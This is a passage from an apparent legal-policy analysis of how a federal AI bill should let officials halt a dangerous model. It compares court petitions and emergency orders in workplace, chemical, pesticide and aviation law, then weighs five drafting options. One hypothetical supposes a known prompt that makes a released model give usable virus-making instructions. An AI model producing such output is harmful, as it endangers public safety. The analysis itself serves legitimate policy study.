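In practice, though, the June letter worked. Anthropic switched the models off the same day. Even a doubtful power is useful in an emergency if companies obey it, so the government would lose something if Congress made one procedure the only one. How much that matters depends on whether one worries more about a dangerous model or about the officials who would hold the power. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic has its priorities wrong. In a passage quoted by Hashim, he writes that the company is more afraid of the government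 enforcing rules against Anthropic than worried about whether the government can enforce rules against everyone.

LawAI, the research group where Bullock works, argues for "radical optionality", which means preserving democratic governments' ability to make good decisions about transformative AI. That is a reason to oppose any permanent ban on older powers, since nobody knows which of them the country will need in 2030, but it is a weaker reason to oppose a ban on using them carelessly.

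Amodei's recent position creates a similar difficulty for the clause. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as writing that a federal bill should "primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling" on safety regulation. Amodei was discussing the states, which he thinks should be free to go further in most areas, but an exclusive-authority clause puts a ceiling on what federal departments can do. He could answer that a state legislature passes a law for everyone, while an official can single out one company, but that supports a ban on singling out companies more than a ban on all executive action outside the procedure.

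### Workplaces, chemicals and aircraft

Cimino compared the draft's court petition with how officials handle urgent workplace and chemical dangers. Both comparisons are accurate in that an official normally has to ask a judge, but the details are less favourable to the draft.

Section 13 of the Occupational Safety and Health Act lets the Labor Secretary petition a federal district court over any condition that could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious physical harm immediately, or before ordinary enforcement could remove the danger. A danger to one worker is enough. The judge can order the employer to fix the problem and keep people out of the area, except those making it safe. If the judge acts without notice to the employer, the order lasts no more than five days.

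Congress chose this procedure deliberately. Early versions of the bill would have let the Labor Department close part of a plant by its own order, but opposition in both chambers led Congress to drop the idea, as the Supreme Court recounted in *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980). That history supports Cimino's argument, because the legislators shared his fear of unilateral executive power.

They also guarded against government inaction. An inspector who finds an imminent danger must tell the workers at once, so they can protect themselves before any judge rules. If the Labor Secretary arbitrarily refuses to go to court, a worker at risk can sue to force him to. No published account of Anthropic's draft mentions a similar check on a Commerce Secretary who fails to act.

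Section 7 of the Toxic Substances Control Act lets the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sue to seize an imminently hazardous chemical or to restrain anyone who makes, sells or uses it. The judge can order a recall or a public warning. A risk is imminent if it is likely to cause serious or widespread injury before the agency could finish an ordinary rule against the chemical. That definition would suit AI well because it compares how soon the harm is likely to occur with how long the slower procedure takes, and the flaw-planting model might meet it.

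The EPA can also impose some restrictions on a chemical as soon as it proposes a rule, if waiting would probably lead to serious or widespread injury. It must first win relief in court under section 7 to impose an outright ban that early. An AI statute could similarly let Commerce order a stronger filter or stop new sign-ups on its own, but require it to go to court to have the model withdrawn.

Chemical law, which Anthropic itself compares to its draft, treats costs differently. Since 2016, the definition of an imminently hazardous chemical has excluded costs and other factors unrelated to risk, so the maker's losses do not affect whether a chemical meets it. Anthropic's draft would direct the judge to consider the harm to the developer. Calvin objects that it gives no matching instruction about the harm of leaving the model online, and the comparison with chemical law supports his objection.

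In other industries, the agency acts first. The head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can issue an emergency order immediately and without notice, and must then begin a proceeding on it. On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight. The next day, the FAA grounded 171 aircraft of that type until airlines had inspected them. The order identified a specific fault and set out how owners could return their planes to service, which the June letter to Anthropic did not do.

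An agency with the power to act first may still act slowly. After a 737 MAX 8 crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, the second such crash in five months, most other major regulators grounded the aircraft before the FAA, which waited until 13 March even though no court was preventing it from acting sooner. A slow or reluctant agency may be more dangerous than a slow judge, and an exclusive-authority clause would make everyone depend on one agency.

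Aviation law also provides for quick review of emergency orders. A pilot or airline that loses its certificate under one has 48 hours to ask the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency, to review whether there was an emergency. The board must answer within five days and decide the full appeal within 60. The order stays in force in the meantime, but officials must defend their claim of an emergency within days if it is challenged.

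The EPA and the Labor Department must each go to court to address some dangers but can act on their own against others. The EPA must sue over an imminently hazardous chemical, but it can suspend a dangerous pesticide immediately. The Labor Department must petition a court about a dangerous factory, but its inspectors can order miners out of a dangerous mine on the spot. This may be partly because the agencies already know more about pesticides and mines. Companies must register a pesticide before selling it, and federal inspectors visit every underground mine at least four times a year. The FAA likewise certifies an aircraft's design before the aircraft carries passengers.

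Frontier AI in 2026 is closer to the factory in this respect. The government usually sees a model briefly before release, if the developer agrees, and relies on others for much of what it learns afterwards, so Cimino's comparison has some force. But a frontier model could do far more damage than one bad machine, and a licensing system like the one in the MONITOR Act would give officials the kind of knowledge that aviation regulators have. The case for letting officials act first would then be much stronger.

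Even with a register, an agency can receive information late. In August 2024 the EPA suspended DCPA, a weedkiller that can harm unborn children, in its first emergency suspension of a pesticide in almost 40 years. It had asked the manufacturer for a crucial study in 2013 but did not receive it until 2022. The agency had the emergency power throughout but lacked the evidence to use it. The episode suggests that officials do not always abuse a power to act first, though they have less political incentive to target a weedkiller company than a famous AI developer.

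### Five ways to write the rule

Two hypothetical cases help compare the options. The first is an emergency. On a Saturday night, government testers discover that a publicly known prompt makes a released model give usable instructions for making a dangerous virus. The developer disputes the result and keeps the model online. The second is an abuse of power. The Commerce Secretary wants to punish a developer whose chief executive has criticised the President, so he declares in a single sentence that the developer's new model threatens national security.

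| Drafting option | In the emergency | In the abusive case |
|---|---|---|
| Full exclusivity, with a petition first | Commerce needs a judge that night, and no other department can act if the petition fails | The order is void, and the Secretary has to show a judge some evidence |
| Exclusivity with a national-security exception | Officials can use an older power at once | The Secretary's sentence may be enough to trigger the exception |
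| A short agency order that lapses unless a court confirms it | Commerce stops the model at once and has a few days to persuade a judge | The developer loses a few days of business |
| A duty to use the AI statute first | Commerce tries the new procedure and turns to an older power if that fails | The Secretary loses time but may still get his way |
| A sunset on the exclusive rule | The chosen rule applies until it expires, and the older powers then return | The developer's protection ends on a known date |

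Full exclusivity is the clearest rule and gives the developer the most protection against an order. It is weak in the emergency partly because only the Commerce Department can file the petition. A drafter could keep one procedure but let several officials use it. For example, the Homeland Security Secretary or the Director of National Intelligence could file if Commerce had not done so within 24 hours of a request. A judge would still have to agree, so the developer would lose little protection, and the country would no longer depend on one Secretary's judgment. A President determined to protect a favoured company could still tell all three officials not to file.

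A national-security exception has the opposite fault. It would keep the older powers available in an emergency, but it would also have covered both disputes that made developers want a clause, since the June letter and the Pentagon's designation both cited national security. A list of specific exceptions would do better. Congress could preserve sanctions on named people, controls on exporting model weights, military operations and the government's choice of its own suppliers, while leaving out any general phrase about security. Officials would lose flexibility to respond to unforeseen dangers, so this option also needs a fast general procedure.

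The short agency order is the best answer to the Saturday night emergency. Anthropic's own framework suggests a version of it, in which an agency might impose provisional remedies in cases of imminent catastrophic risk, subject to a court upholding them within a set period. Oddly, the draft bill, as reported, does not include one. The order should lapse automatically unless Commerce goes to court and has it upheld. The developer should not have to sue to end it, because a company that sells to the government, or fears its next letter, may not want to.

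Workplace law allows five days for a court order without notice, and the aviation board has five days to review an emergency. A similar limit on the order would give Commerce time to write up its evidence and a judge time to read it. A much longer order would start to resemble the June controls, which lasted eighteen days and ended in a negotiated settlement.

Even a five-day order can do damage. A Secretary could time one for the week of a major launch, or threaten to, and extract a promise from the developer in return for not issuing it. He could also issue a second order when the first one lapsed. The statute should allow only one order for each model unless Commerce has new evidence, and require the official who signs any later order to state that evidence in writing. These limits would shorten abuses and leave a record of them, though they would not prevent them all.

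A short-term order also needs some exclusivity to work. If Commerce could still send an export letter with no time limit, a Secretary with weak evidence would not choose an order that expired in five days. Congress should therefore bar officials from using older powers to withdraw a model from American users because of its capabilities. This rule is narrower than the one in Anthropic's draft and would be easier to defend, because the government would get a faster power in exchange for the ones it lost.

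As a compromise, legislators who are unwilling to cancel other executive powers could require the executive to use the AI statute first. Similarly, the foreign-investment law lets the President block a transaction only if, in his judgment, most other laws do not give him adequate authority. That limit is weak because a court will not second-guess his judgment. An AI statute would need a test that a judge could apply, such as whether Commerce had filed a petition and received a ruling.

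The drafter would also have to decide what happens if the judge refuses the petition. The refusal would be only advisory if Commerce could send an export letter about the same danger the next morning. But if it barred every other order on the same facts, the duty to petition would act as an exclusive-authority clause once the judge had refused. A sensible middle position might let officials use an older power only if they had new evidence or a purpose the judge had not considered, such as keeping the model from a particular foreign army.

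A sunset clause would limit the harm if Congress got any of this wrong. Congress would have only one shutdown to learn from when it wrote the rule, and the technology changes every few months. If the exclusive rule expired after three years, legislators could review how many orders Commerce had issued, how many judges had confirmed, and whether any danger had fallen outside the statute.

A sunset also has drawbacks. A hostile Secretary might wait for it, and developers would need favours from Congress every three years, which would not make them more independent of Washington. Congress also sometimes lets laws lapse by accident, as it did with the Defense Production Act in 2025. The sunset should therefore apply only to the bar on older powers. If the short-order power expired on the same day, the government would have to go back to letters like the one it sent in June.
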